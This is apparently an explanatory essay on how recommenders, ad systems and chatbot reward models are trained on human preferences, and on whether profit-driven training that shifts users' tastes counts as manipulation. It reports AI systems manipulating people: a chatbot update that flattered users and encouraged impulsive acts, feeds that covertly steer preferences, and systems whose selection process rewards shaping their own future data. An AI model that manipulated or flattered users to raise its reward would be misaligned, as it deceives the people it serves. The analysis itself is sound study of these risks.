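# Ethical objections to optimising models of human preferences for profit

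## What a preference model is and how companies train and use one

Companies train recommender systems, advertising systems and chatbots to predict what people like, then adjust them step by step to raise a quantity that earns the company money. Critics object that a system can raise this quantity either by serving the wants people already have or by changing those wants, and that the training rewards both equally. They regard changing people's wants for profit as manipulation and conclude that companies or governments should restrain systems that do it.

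A preference model is a function fitted to data that predicts how much a person, or people in general, will favour an option. Recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts each user sees, use one to rank the candidates. Advertising systems use one to match advertisements to people, and chatbot developers use one during training to score draft answers. Every preference model starts from some record of what people prefer, but "prefer" can mean several things that differ in practice.

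### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer, for example in a survey, a star rating or a choice between two chatbot answers. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person prefers from what they click, watch or buy. Economists have relied on revealed preferences since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 because they let economists infer what people want from their choices, without asking them.

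What people say they want and what they choose can both mislead. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that people may misreport what they want, and that the wording of a question can sway the answer. Behaviour can mislead because people can only choose from what is in front of them. Someone who watches the least dull of ten videos may have wanted none of them. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, draw a deeper difficulty from a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Nobody can work out from behaviour both what a person prefers and how rationally the person acts without first making an assumption about what counts as acting well. A man who finishes a bag of crisps may have wanted the whole bag, or may have wanted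 a handful and failed to stop, and his behaviour is the same in both cases.

This is why many writers appeal to what a person would endorse on reflection, with full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues note that those conditions already embody a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. Some people feel that their real wants surface in emotional moments rather than calm ones. Companies also can't observe reflective preferences directly, so designers who care about them usually fall back on what people state.

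The gap between what people say they want and what they do is easy to find on social media. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources scored as unreliable by NewsGuard, which rates news outlets. When the participants built a feed for an imaginary user, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. The study describes how people explain the gap to themselves. It doesn't estimate how common the gap is, because it had only 20 participants and the researchers deliberately left out the four survey respondents who showed no gap.

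Impulse is one reason the time users spend on a platform may not show how much they benefit from it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2". If system 2 made every choice, longer sessions would generally mean happier users, and a platform could reasonably treat time spent as a measure of benefit. When system 1 makes some of the choices, a user may stay longer than they would prefer on reflection.

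### How tastes become numbers

*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the classic method for recommenders. The method represents each user and each item as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each position in the list stands for a property that helps predict what people like. To predict how much a user will like an item, the system multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results (the dot product).

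In an invented example, suppose each list has two numbers, the first tracking comedy and the second violence. A user whose list is (0.9, −0.5) enjoys comedy and dislikes violence. A comic film at (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67 for her, and a war film at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 − 0.45 = −0.36. Real systems use far longer lists, and nobody decides in advance what each number represents. Training finds the numbers that best reproduce the record of past behaviour.

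The "For You" feed on the social network X is a current example. The company released the code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and revised it in May. X (2026) describes a component that turns the user's history and each post into vectors, then uses their dot product to find promising posts from accounts the user does not follow. A larger neural network then estimates the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions on a candidate post, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering on it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Nearly all of these actions are revealed preferences, though pressing the "not interested" button comes close to stating one.

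A chatbot needs a different design because it writes a new answer each time instead of choosing from existing options. Developers therefore build a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), they usually make one by adding a small layer that outputs a score to a language model. They train it on a large set of comparisons, in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Unlike a user vector, which describes one person, a reward model usually represents people in general.

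To get from comparisons to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. A lead of two points gives 88%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Because the predictions depend only on differences, adding 100 to every score would not change them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

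The rule assumes a theory of human choice. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the general version, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. In this theory, people mostly choose what is best for them but make random mistakes, and a parameter β sets how rare those mistakes are. When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows, they come closer to always choosing what is best. Tan and colleagues object that real mistakes are often systematic, since framing and fear of loss push many people in the same direction. They also doubt that one number can represent everything a person cares about when different values are hard to compare.

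Pooling many people's choices causes problems even if the rule fits each person perfectly. Suppose three people prefer answer A by one point and a fourth prefers answer B by ten. Each of the first three picks A 73% of the time and the fourth almost never does, so A wins about 55% of the pooled comparisons and the reward model ranks it first. But B is better by 1.75 points on average across the four people. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses this problem in general by comparing the best average satisfaction any system could achieve with the average that the standard training method delivers. In the worst case, the ratio between the two grows exponentially with β or has no upper limit, depending on which pairs of answers people compare. We can infer little about the typical chatbot from this worst case, but it means that training on human preferences does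 not guarantee a model that pleases people even on average.

### Training in two stages

A preference model has many numerical settings, which at first predict people's choices poorly. Training corrects them by gradient steps, one comparison at a time. If a person chose answer A, the computer works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each setting would raise the probability that the model assigns to A, and by how much. It then moves each setting a little in the direction that raises it.

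The size of the correction depends on how wrong the model was. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the correction to the difference in scores is proportional to one minus the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, the correction is proportional to 0.27 if the person chose A, and to 0.73 in the opposite direction if they chose B. After enough comparisons, the scores settle at values that predict people's choices about as well as the model can.

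After fitting the reward model to people's preferences, developers hold it fixed and train the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot writes several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and gradient steps make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call the two stages together reinforcement learning from human feedback. It is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on problems with checkable solutions.

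Developers normally limit how far the chatbot can move from its starting model during the second stage, because the reward model only approximates what people want, and training too hard for a high score produces a chatbot that exploits the reward model's errors. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A number τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/τ) and rescales. If two answers were equally likely at first and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ is 1. When τ is 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely, so the chatbot almost always gives it over the other.

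For a recommender, the second stage can be as simple as sorting items by score and showing the top of the list. The company then adds the resulting clicks to the data for the next round of fitting.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was then training ChatGPT with several reward signals, which covered whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked them. The choice of signals and their relative weights shaped the result. In April 2025 an update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The small group of users who tried the updated model before launch seemed to like it, but it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company's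 early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, so the episode is evidence that asking people what they think is not enough to avoid the faults of click data.

### What a market setting adds

The method does not require a profit motive. A public library could train a recommender on loans and ratings with the same vectors and gradient steps. A commercial setting changes who picks the objective (the quantity that training is meant to increase) and what they get paid for.

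The choice of objective affects how a feed ranks posts, even when the user's tastes and the model's predictions stay the same. Suppose a feed like X's gives one post a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another post a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the first post ranks higher, by 0.11 to 0.07. If the company raises the weight on replies to 5, the second ranks higher, by 0.19 to 0.15. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, an analysis of the formula that X's predecessor had published, reports that platforms often adjust such weights. Users can give negative feedback, which that formula weighted heavily, but they do not set the weights.

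Franklin and colleagues write that companies design recommenders to get people to click, buy and stay longer. They add that the industry had largely abandoned systems that drew on users' ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. That reason is sensible if the aim is to predict behaviour, but poor if the aim is to find out what people value.

How a firm earns its money determines which behaviour it most needs to predict. Advertising is the largest case. If an advertiser pays two dollars per click, showing the advertisement to someone with a 3% chance of clicking brings in six cents on average, against two cents for someone with a 1% chance, so better predictions directly raise revenue. Extra time in the app also raises revenue, because it creates more places to put advertisements. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third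 quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier. In *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a report for the Chinese outlet DoNews, Yang (2026) writes that Meta showed 10% more advertisements, at an average price 14% higher, to 3.64 billion daily users. Combined, those two increases come to about 25%, nearly all of the growth.

A shop such as Amazon earns money when a recommended product sells. A subscription service such as Netflix earns money when members stay subscribed, so an extra hour of viewing matters mainly as a sign that a member will stay. Chatbot companies have relied heavily on subscriptions, though some have begun to carry advertising. Firms in all these businesses have a reason to train on time spent, even though it is not income in itself, because they can measure it the same day, while a cancellation may take months to happen.

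The objective need not include revenue. None of the 15 predictions in X's formula concerns money, and a separate module places the advertisements among the posts. The feed raises a weighted sum of predicted actions, which the company has reason to think will bring in revenue. That sum goes up when the system fits its users better. It also goes up if users change in ways that make them click and reply more, which is steering, and the arithmetic of a gradient step is the same in both cases.

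## How training for profit can reward changing the user

Training rewards a model for changing users only if the resulting gain is included in the data used to compute the gradient updates, and often it isn't. For example, a model fitted to last month's clicks isn't rewarded for its effect on next month's users. Other common ways of training and choosing models do reward such effects, and a company can adopt these methods without anyone deciding to change what people want.

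### When a model changes the people it predicts

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that developers use a model on new cases from the same source as the data they fitted it to, and that this source doesn't change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens when the model affects the source. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative and counts recommendations among them, since recommendations shape what people like and therefore what they consume.

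Let θ be the model's settings. Let z be one record of data, such as a user, a video and whether she watched it. The loss, loss(θ; z), measures how badly the model does on that record, and a firm that cares about profit can use profit with a minus sign. Finally, D(θ) is the population of records that appears once the firm has put the model with settings θ to use. The performative risk is the average loss on that population:

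PR(θ) = E[loss(θ; z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The settings appear twice on the right, once because they determine the model's predictions and once because they influence what people do. A small change in θ therefore changes the risk in two ways, and the gradient is a sum of two terms. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, derive a version of this formula:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇loss(θ; z)] + E[loss(θ; z) · ∇log p(z; θ)]

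Here ∇ means the rate of change as each setting varies, p(z; θ) is the probability of seeing record z once the model is in use, and both averages are taken over D(θ). The first term gives the change in settings that would fit people better, with the people held fixed, and the second gives the change that would make costly records rarer and profitable ones more common, with the scoring held fixed. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) divides the risk in the same way and calls the two routes learning and steering.

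Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to clicks. Suppose half of a site's users are sports fans. Without the site's influence, fans click on a sports video 70% of the time and other users 30% of the time. The model has one setting, θ, and predicts a click with probability 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for other users. The site promotes the video to people it expects to click, so its predictions are partly self-fulfilling. Each 0.1 added to θ raises fans' true probability of clicking by 0.02 and lowers other users' by 0.02. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

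A developer who fits the model to the old data chooses θ = 0.2. Once the site uses the model, fans click 74% of the time instead of the predicted 70%, so the developer retrains. Repeated retraining settles at θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% for fans and they do click 75% of the time. But the performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and fans click only 77% of the time. The model now overestimates how often the fans it has influenced will click, but its average loss is lower, at 0.183 against 0.188. This is because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the actual difference larger, and people who click 77% of the time are easier to predict than people who click 75% of the time.

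Even when revenue isn't involved, as in this example, a system trained only to make accurate predictions can gain from making people more predictable. If the system is trained for profit and some tastes earn more than others, it can also gain from steering people toward the tastes that earn more.

### A firm that earns more from some tastes than others

An invented example with one user is enough to show how this works. Let the number u stand for her taste, on a scale where higher values mean a liking for content that brings in more money, such as shopping videos. She starts at u = 0.2. In each round the firm shows her content x on the same scale, and her taste moves a tenth of the way towards it:

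u' = u + 0.1(x − u)

The firm's profit in the round is −(x − u')² + u'. The first term is the cost of a mismatch between the content and her taste, and the second is there because the firm earns more from her as her taste rises.

A firm that ignores its effect on her taste treats u' as equal to u. The best content is then x = u, a perfect match. Her taste stays at 0.2, and the firm earns 0.2 in every round.

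Now suppose that the firm counts the effect. Write d for the distance between the content and her current taste, x − u. Her new taste is u + 0.1d, which leaves a mismatch of 0.9d, so the profit is

u + 0.1d − 0.81d²

This is largest when d = 0.1/1.62, or about 0.062. The firm shows her content slightly above her taste, losing 0.003 on the match and gaining 0.006 from the change in her taste. The same calculation holds whatever her taste is, so the firm does this in every round. After 100 rounds her taste is about 0.82, and the firm's profit has risen from 0.20 a round to 0.81.

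The gradient leads to the same result. At x = u the learning part is zero, because the match is perfect. The steering part is 0.1, the product of how far her taste moves per unit of x and what the firm earns per unit of taste. A firm that follows only the learning part stops at u, while one that follows the sum continues past u until the growing cost of the mismatch cancels the gain from steering.

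Ratings would not reveal any of this. In each round the content misses her new taste by 0.056, which is small compared with the 0.62 her taste eventually moves. If she gives a star rating after watching, she judges the content by the taste she has just acquired, and she is nearly as satisfied in round 100 as in round 1. The last round's content would have missed her original taste by 0.67, and the penalty for the mismatch would have been about 150 times as high. Engagement figures have the same problem. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that such figures assign no value to a change in preferences. A system could change everything a user wanted and still appear to perform well, so long as she stayed engaged.

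How far this applies to real products depends partly on whether some tastes earn more than others. If every taste earned the same, u' would drop out of the profit formula, and the firm would do best with a perfect match even after counting its influence. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to expect earnings to differ: more content may be available for some tastes, and a strong liking for one kind of content may produce more engagement than a mild liking for many.

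The drift also depends on tastes staying where the content leaves them. If her taste instead falls back a tenth of the way towards its original value in each round, a pull as strong as that of the content, it levels off at about 0.26 and steering has very little effect. If it falls back only a hundredth of the way, it levels off at about 0.76. Two firms with the same incentive could therefore have very different effects, and we can only tell which case is more realistic from data on people.

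If a patient firm values each round's profit at 90% of the previous round's, a lasting rise in her taste is worth ten times its value in a single round, so the firm shows her content ten times as far from her taste. Her taste reaches 0.82 in ten rounds. The firm loses money in the first round, and the mismatch is 0.56 in every round, which she would surely notice. In this model, ratings can therefore be used to detect fast drift but not slow drift.

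Under other assumptions about taste, ratings can be misleading. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, measure a user's liking for an item by a dot product, as the classic recommenders do, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each time the user sees an item, her taste moves towards it if she likes it and away from it if she doesn't. With a step size of 0.1, someone whose liking for an item starts at 0.2 reaches 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.96 after 30. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising ratings is almost trivial under this rule, since a recommender only has to find an item the user likes slightly and keep showing it. Its ratings would keep rising, and a company could easily mistake this for the system learning its users' tastes. They also mention boredom, which has the opposite effect but isn't in their model.

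### How much a firm can gain by steering

Hardt and colleagues wanted a number for how far a firm could push its users, whether or not it chose to. They call it performative power. Suppose that a firm could take any action f from some set F, such as deploying one of several ranking models. Let z_i be the data for user i as things stand, and z_i(f) the data that the same user would produce if the firm took action f. Then

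P = the largest value, over all f in F, of the average over users of E[dist(z_i, z_i(f))]

where dist is a chosen measure of how different two records are. P is thus the average change in users under whichever action would change them most. An investigator can study hours of a certain kind of video, spending or anything else measurable, and doesn't need to know what the firm is trying to maximise.

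Performative power limits what steering can add to ordinary learning:

PR(supervised) ≤ PR(optimal) + 4·L·P

The left side is the risk of the model that best fits past data, measured after the firm has deployed it and people have reacted. PR(optimal) is the lowest risk that any available model could reach, counting its effect on people. L is the most that the loss can change when a person's data change by one unit. If P is zero, the two risks are equal and a firm can do no better than fit past data. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price-taker, a seller too small to affect the market price.

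No action moves the population further than P from its current state, so the populations produced by any two models are at most 2P apart. Moving a given model from one of these populations to another therefore changes its average loss by at most 2·L·P. The supervised model has the lowest average loss of any model on the population it was trained on, so its loss there is no higher than that of the model that would be optimal after deployment. When people react to whichever model is deployed, the supervised model's loss may rise by up to 2·L·P, and the optimal model's may fall by up to 2·L·P. The supervised model's loss after deployment is therefore at most 4·L·P higher than the optimal model's.

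Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) acknowledge in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that this upper bound can be far above the actual gain. Suppose that all content in the one-user example lies between 0 and 1. The firm can then move the user's taste by at most 0.08 in the first round, by showing x = 1, so P = 0.08. Profit changes by at most 3 per unit of taste, so L = 3 and the bound is 0.96. The actual gain from steering in that round is 0.003.

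A low P can also understate a firm's power over its users, because P is defined for an action at one moment and a firm acts on its users repeatedly. In the same example, a firm that showed x = 1 for 100 rounds would bring her taste almost to 1, so P for the whole period is about 0.8, ten times the figure for one round. Anyone who measures performative power therefore has to choose a period to measure it over. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) addresses the technical side of this problem, where people adapt slowly and the data depend both on the current model and on the state people were in before it was introduced.

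Hardt and colleagues stress that power is different from harm. A large P means that a firm could change people a great deal, but it takes further argument to show that the change would be bad for them. In their model, P rises when a firm can tailor its decisions to each user and falls when users have good alternatives.

### Which training methods count the effect on users

Supervised learning on past data does not reward a model for changing users, because adjusting the model's parameters cannot alter data that has already been recorded. A model that predicts whether a user will like or reply to a post is normally trained this way. Companies retrain such models often, and each new batch of data reflects what the last model did to people, but every round of training treats its batch as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if people react mildly enough to the model, retraining settles at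 a stable point, where the model is the best possible fit to the population it has produced. Retraining may never settle if people react strongly.

A stable point can be a poor result for the firm. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to an echo chamber, because the incoming data never contradict the model even when a different model would do better. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic construct a case in which methods for finding stable points reach the highest possible performative risk. A firm in that position would have a commercial reason to look beyond past data.

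The steering part is difficult to calculate directly, because a firm sees how people react to a model only after deploying it. Izzo and colleagues' first method compares several past deployments, estimates how the population shifted as the model's settings changed, and adds the missing term to the gradient. A firm that did this would know it was modelling its influence on people. But companies can include the steering part in easier ways that don't require this knowledge.

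Reinforcement learning on long-run returns can reward changing the user. The system tries actions, records the reward that follows and makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. If the reward is a user's total watch time over three months, a recommendation in the first week gets credit for everything she watches afterwards. The update is the same whether the recommendation introduced her to a subject she already would have loved or gave her a habit that keeps her watching, and no part of the system needs to represent her taste or how it changes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift preferences. In 2022 they named YouTube and Meta among the companies behind notable work on this kind of recommender.

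The length of the horizon matters more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning. Training a chatbot on one answer at a time with a fixed reward model is also reinforcement learning, but the fixed scores cannot rise because a user has changed. The incentive to steer users can return if a developer instead rewards the chatbot for whether a user comes back next month, or keeps updating the reward model with ratings from people who have spent months talking to the chatbot. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make the general point in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that human feedback doesn't remove the problem, since altering people's preferences is one way to get better feedback from them.

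Testing and selection can also reward changing the user. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users and keeps the version with the better results. Those results come from users the version has already influenced, which is why Hardt and colleagues class such tests with the methods that take steering into account. Suppose the firm in the one-user example tests a feed that matches tastes exactly against one that aims 0.062 above them. After one round their profits are 0.200 and 0.203, and a noisy test might not detect the difference. By round 100 they are 0.20 and 0.81. The longer the test runs, the more clearly the steering feed wins, even if engineers built both feeds by supervised learning and nobody on the team has thought about what either does to tastes. A company can reward steering in the same way if it chooses the weights on likes and replies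 in a feed's formula by comparing long-run results.

Krueger and colleagues studied how selection can introduce steering even when the training itself seems to rule it out. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed if the training method would lead the system to that behaviour given enough data and capacity, and hidden if it would not. They built very simple tasks to distinguish the two. In one, the system had to guess two random quantities, and the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step, so a system could improve its later score by doing worse now. Ordinary gradient training did not produce this behaviour.

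The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. The inner training was still short-sighted, and the measure of success had not changed. Yet with large populations, the systems often learned to exploit the opportunity. A few copies happened to behave in ways that improved their own future data, which raised their scores, so the outer loop copied them.

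A second task was a prisoner's dilemma in which the system played against its own previous move. Defecting always raised the immediate reward but lowered the next one by more, so a system that cared only about the present should have defected every time. With the outer loop, many systems cooperated. Even without it, a common method called Q-learning, set to ignore all future reward, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It had learned to associate cooperation with good rewards, because a system that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating on the previous turn. Setting a system to consider only the current step's reward therefore does not reliably make it short-sighted.

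In a final simulation of a news site, seeing an article raised a user's interest in similar ones, and poorly served users visited less often. Across 20 runs, the outer loop produced more accurate predictions sooner but also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among equally accurate systems, those with the outer loop caused more drift only if they were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker systems could not learn to improve their results by changing users' interests.

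The researchers built the drift into the simulation and tested whether selection would make it worse, which it did. The result therefore doesn't show how strongly real news sites affect their readers. The simulation also used an automated outer loop rather than a company's product team. A team's A/B tests share the feature that mattered, because they keep whatever scored best among the people it affected. But a team that runs a few dozen tests a year selects far less intensively than an algorithm that selects every ten steps, so the effect may be weaker.

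### Incentives and side effects

A system can change what people want without any incentive to do so. In the sports example, retraining takes no account of the model's influence on fans, but still raises their chance of clicking from 70% to 75%. Following the full gradient raises it to 77%. Most of the shift is therefore a side effect of predicting and promoting, and would remain if the company removed all steering from the training. In the one-user example, however, a firm that only learns causes no drift, so all of it comes from the incentive.

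*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an incentive to control a user's opinions from a side effect on them. It uses a diagram in which arrows represent causes. They run from the posts a system chooses to the user's opinions, and from her opinions to her clicks, which are the system's reward. The system can have an incentive to control her opinions only if a path runs from its choice of posts, through her opinions, to the reward. If her opinions change but the change cannot affect the reward, the change is a side effect. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) applies the same test to recommenders and adds that a system has a goal of influencing opinions only if doing so raises its expected reward.

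One proposal to avoid rewarding the system for changing a user's opinions is to reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of her original opinions, instead of her actual clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points to a weakness in this proposal. Developers usually fit such a model to past clicks, so people's reactions to recommendations can influence the predicted clicks too.

Whether removing the incentive to change users is enough depends on how easily people change by accident. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give the example of a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet. If tastes are similarly robust, a system with no incentive to change them will mostly leave them alone, so the incentive is the main concern. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political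 beliefs may be fairly robust in this way, but they offer this as a hypothesis and call proving such robustness an open problem. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, by contrast, a recommender that keeps showing a single item will eventually remake a user's taste, even if it isn't optimising anything.

Krueger and colleagues would rather remove an incentive to change people than add an incentive to keep them the same, because they don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or new evidence.

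Users might change just as much under a system with no incentive to change them, so evidence of change does not prove that the training rewarded it. A system with the incentive may also lack the data or capacity to act on it. To test whether the incentive has an effect, a researcher can train the same system twice, with and without credit for its later effects on users, and compare how much users change. Krueger and colleagues' comparison with and without the outer loop comes close to this design. A company could run a similar test on its own platform by comparing a recommender trained on long-run returns with one trained on immediate clicks, provided that it measured what users wanted before and after as well as how long they stayed.

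## The argument that it is manipulation

Critics who call this kind of training manipulative rely on an argument with five premises:

1. A firm trains a system to raise a quantity that earns the firm money.
2. Changing what users want is one way to raise that quantity.
3. The training keeps whatever raises the quantity, whether or not it gives users a reason to want something different.
4. Influencing people by means selected in this way is manipulation.
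5. Manipulation is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong.

If all five are true, a firm does wrong when its system changes what users want in this way, unless something outweighs the wrong.

The first three premises describe training, and all three hold only for systems whose training or selection includes the steering part of the gradient, such as a feed trained on months of watch time. The last two are philosophical and hard to defend together, because definitions of manipulation broad enough to include the training tend to include harmless behaviour as well.

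The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, lists tactics people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, charm, peer pressure and exaggerating the advantages of a choice. Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion would cover all of these, but it would also cover dressing smartly for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation. Philosophers have therefore looked for a narrower definition.

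Two invented cases help to compare their answers. In the first, a woman starts using a video app to learn to cook. The company trained its feed to raise total watch time over three months. The feed gradually moves her from recipes to quarrels between chefs, because people with similar histories watched more when it did so. By the end she wants the quarrels and rarely cooks. In the second, a man asks a chatbot whether to quit his job to open a restaurant. The company trained the chatbot on users' ratings, which were higher for encouraging answers, and it praises his weak plan. Nobody at either company planned these effects or knows about them. The second premise fits the chatbot less well than the feed, because the chatbot's training rewarded answers that please people, and the man's stronger wish to open a restaurant is a side effect.

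### Hidden influence and pressure

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. They think digital systems are unusually well suited to manipulation because companies' records reveal individual weaknesses as well as common ones, an app can adapt to its user from moment to moment, and people stop noticing an interface once they are used to it.

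The cook knows that software picks her videos, and probably that the company wants her to keep watching, but not that the feed has moved her from recipes to quarrels. She could not easily find out, because each step was small, so the influence is covert. Whether it exploits a weakness depends on why the quarrels hold her attention, and whether it is intentional depends on whose intentions count. The chatbot is a weaker case, because the man can see the praise and may recognise it as flattery, and Susser and colleagues say that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of the strategy.

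The main objection to their account is to that restriction, since guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious to their target. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds the example of the "roach motel", a subscription that is easy to start and exhausting to cancel. Customers know what the company is doing. Klenk also worries that if manipulation is defined as hidden, people will try to stop it by teaching users to spot it instead of regulating the firms that do it. Susser and colleagues themselves doubt that a notice would be enough. They argue that a user would have to understand who was behind the influence, what strategy they were using and why in order to neutralise it.

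Philosophers who treat manipulation as pressure start from cases in which the manipulator attaches a penalty to refusal, but one too mild to amount to coercion. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. By this standard neither of the two systems manipulates anyone, because the cook can close the app and the man can ignore the advice without penalty. Uber came closer when, as Susser and colleagues describe, it reminded drivers who tried to log off how near they were to an earnings goal. The feed could still be manipulative in another way, because most of these philosophers regard pressure as only one form of manipulation.

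### Errors and bad reasons

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, by dwelling on something that matters little to the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a trickery account because it extends the idea of deception from false beliefs to other faults.

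Both users end up with faults of this kind. The man has a false belief about his plan, and the cook, who came to learn a skill, mostly attends to something that does not help her learn it. But Noggle's version uses the influencer's own standards, so a manipulator has to be trying to cause what he himself regards as a fault. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes the account as influencer-centred for that reason. Nobody at either company is trying to cause such a fault, so neither system counts as manipulative on this account. The verdict would be less clear if the chatbot company discovered that its model praised weak plans and kept it anyway because the ratings were good.

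Noggle broadened the account in 2020 and defended the new version in a 2025 book. He now defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. This definition can include pressure, since someone who gives in to nagging often knows better. It also fits the familiar experience of still watching a feed at midnight while thinking one ought to stop. It fits the cook less well once she wants the quarrels wholeheartedly, because watching them no longer goes against her judgement. A critic would have to show that the new desire is itself a mistake. The charge of manipulation is therefore harder to make against a feed that changes someone's wants completely than against one that leaves her torn. The chatbot is a clearer case, because its praise works by giving the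 man a false belief, though Klenk points out that the revised account still requires an intention to cause the mistake.

Two other philosophers whom the encyclopedia discusses, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo, define manipulation in terms of people's reasons. For Gorin, it is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, and it can work through a person's reasoning without bypassing it. A company that trains on watch time knows that this doesn't measure how good people's reasons for watching are, so its failure to track reasons could be called deliberate, even though nobody chose the quarrels. The same goes for a company that trains a chatbot on ratings. Renzo also requires the manipulator to interfere with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, with the aim of making her fall short. The video company has no such aim and would have been just as content if its viewer had watched recipes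 for as many hours. Both systems therefore manipulate people by Gorin's definition, if "deliberately" is read generously, but not by Renzo's.

The encyclopedia's main criticism of such accounts is that "reasons" can mean many things, and a change in preferences makes the problem worse. If the cook's reasons depend on what she wants, she has a good reason to watch quarrels by the end, so the feed now tracks her reasons even though it failed to track the ones she started with.

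### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own account fits the argument best. He gives the example of an automated A/B test that adopts whichever version of a web page sells most. The winning version may include a dark pattern, a design that exploits users' weaknesses, even though the site's owner wanted an effective page and never meant to trick anyone. Klenk thinks the owner still acts manipulatively by not caring how the page gets its results.

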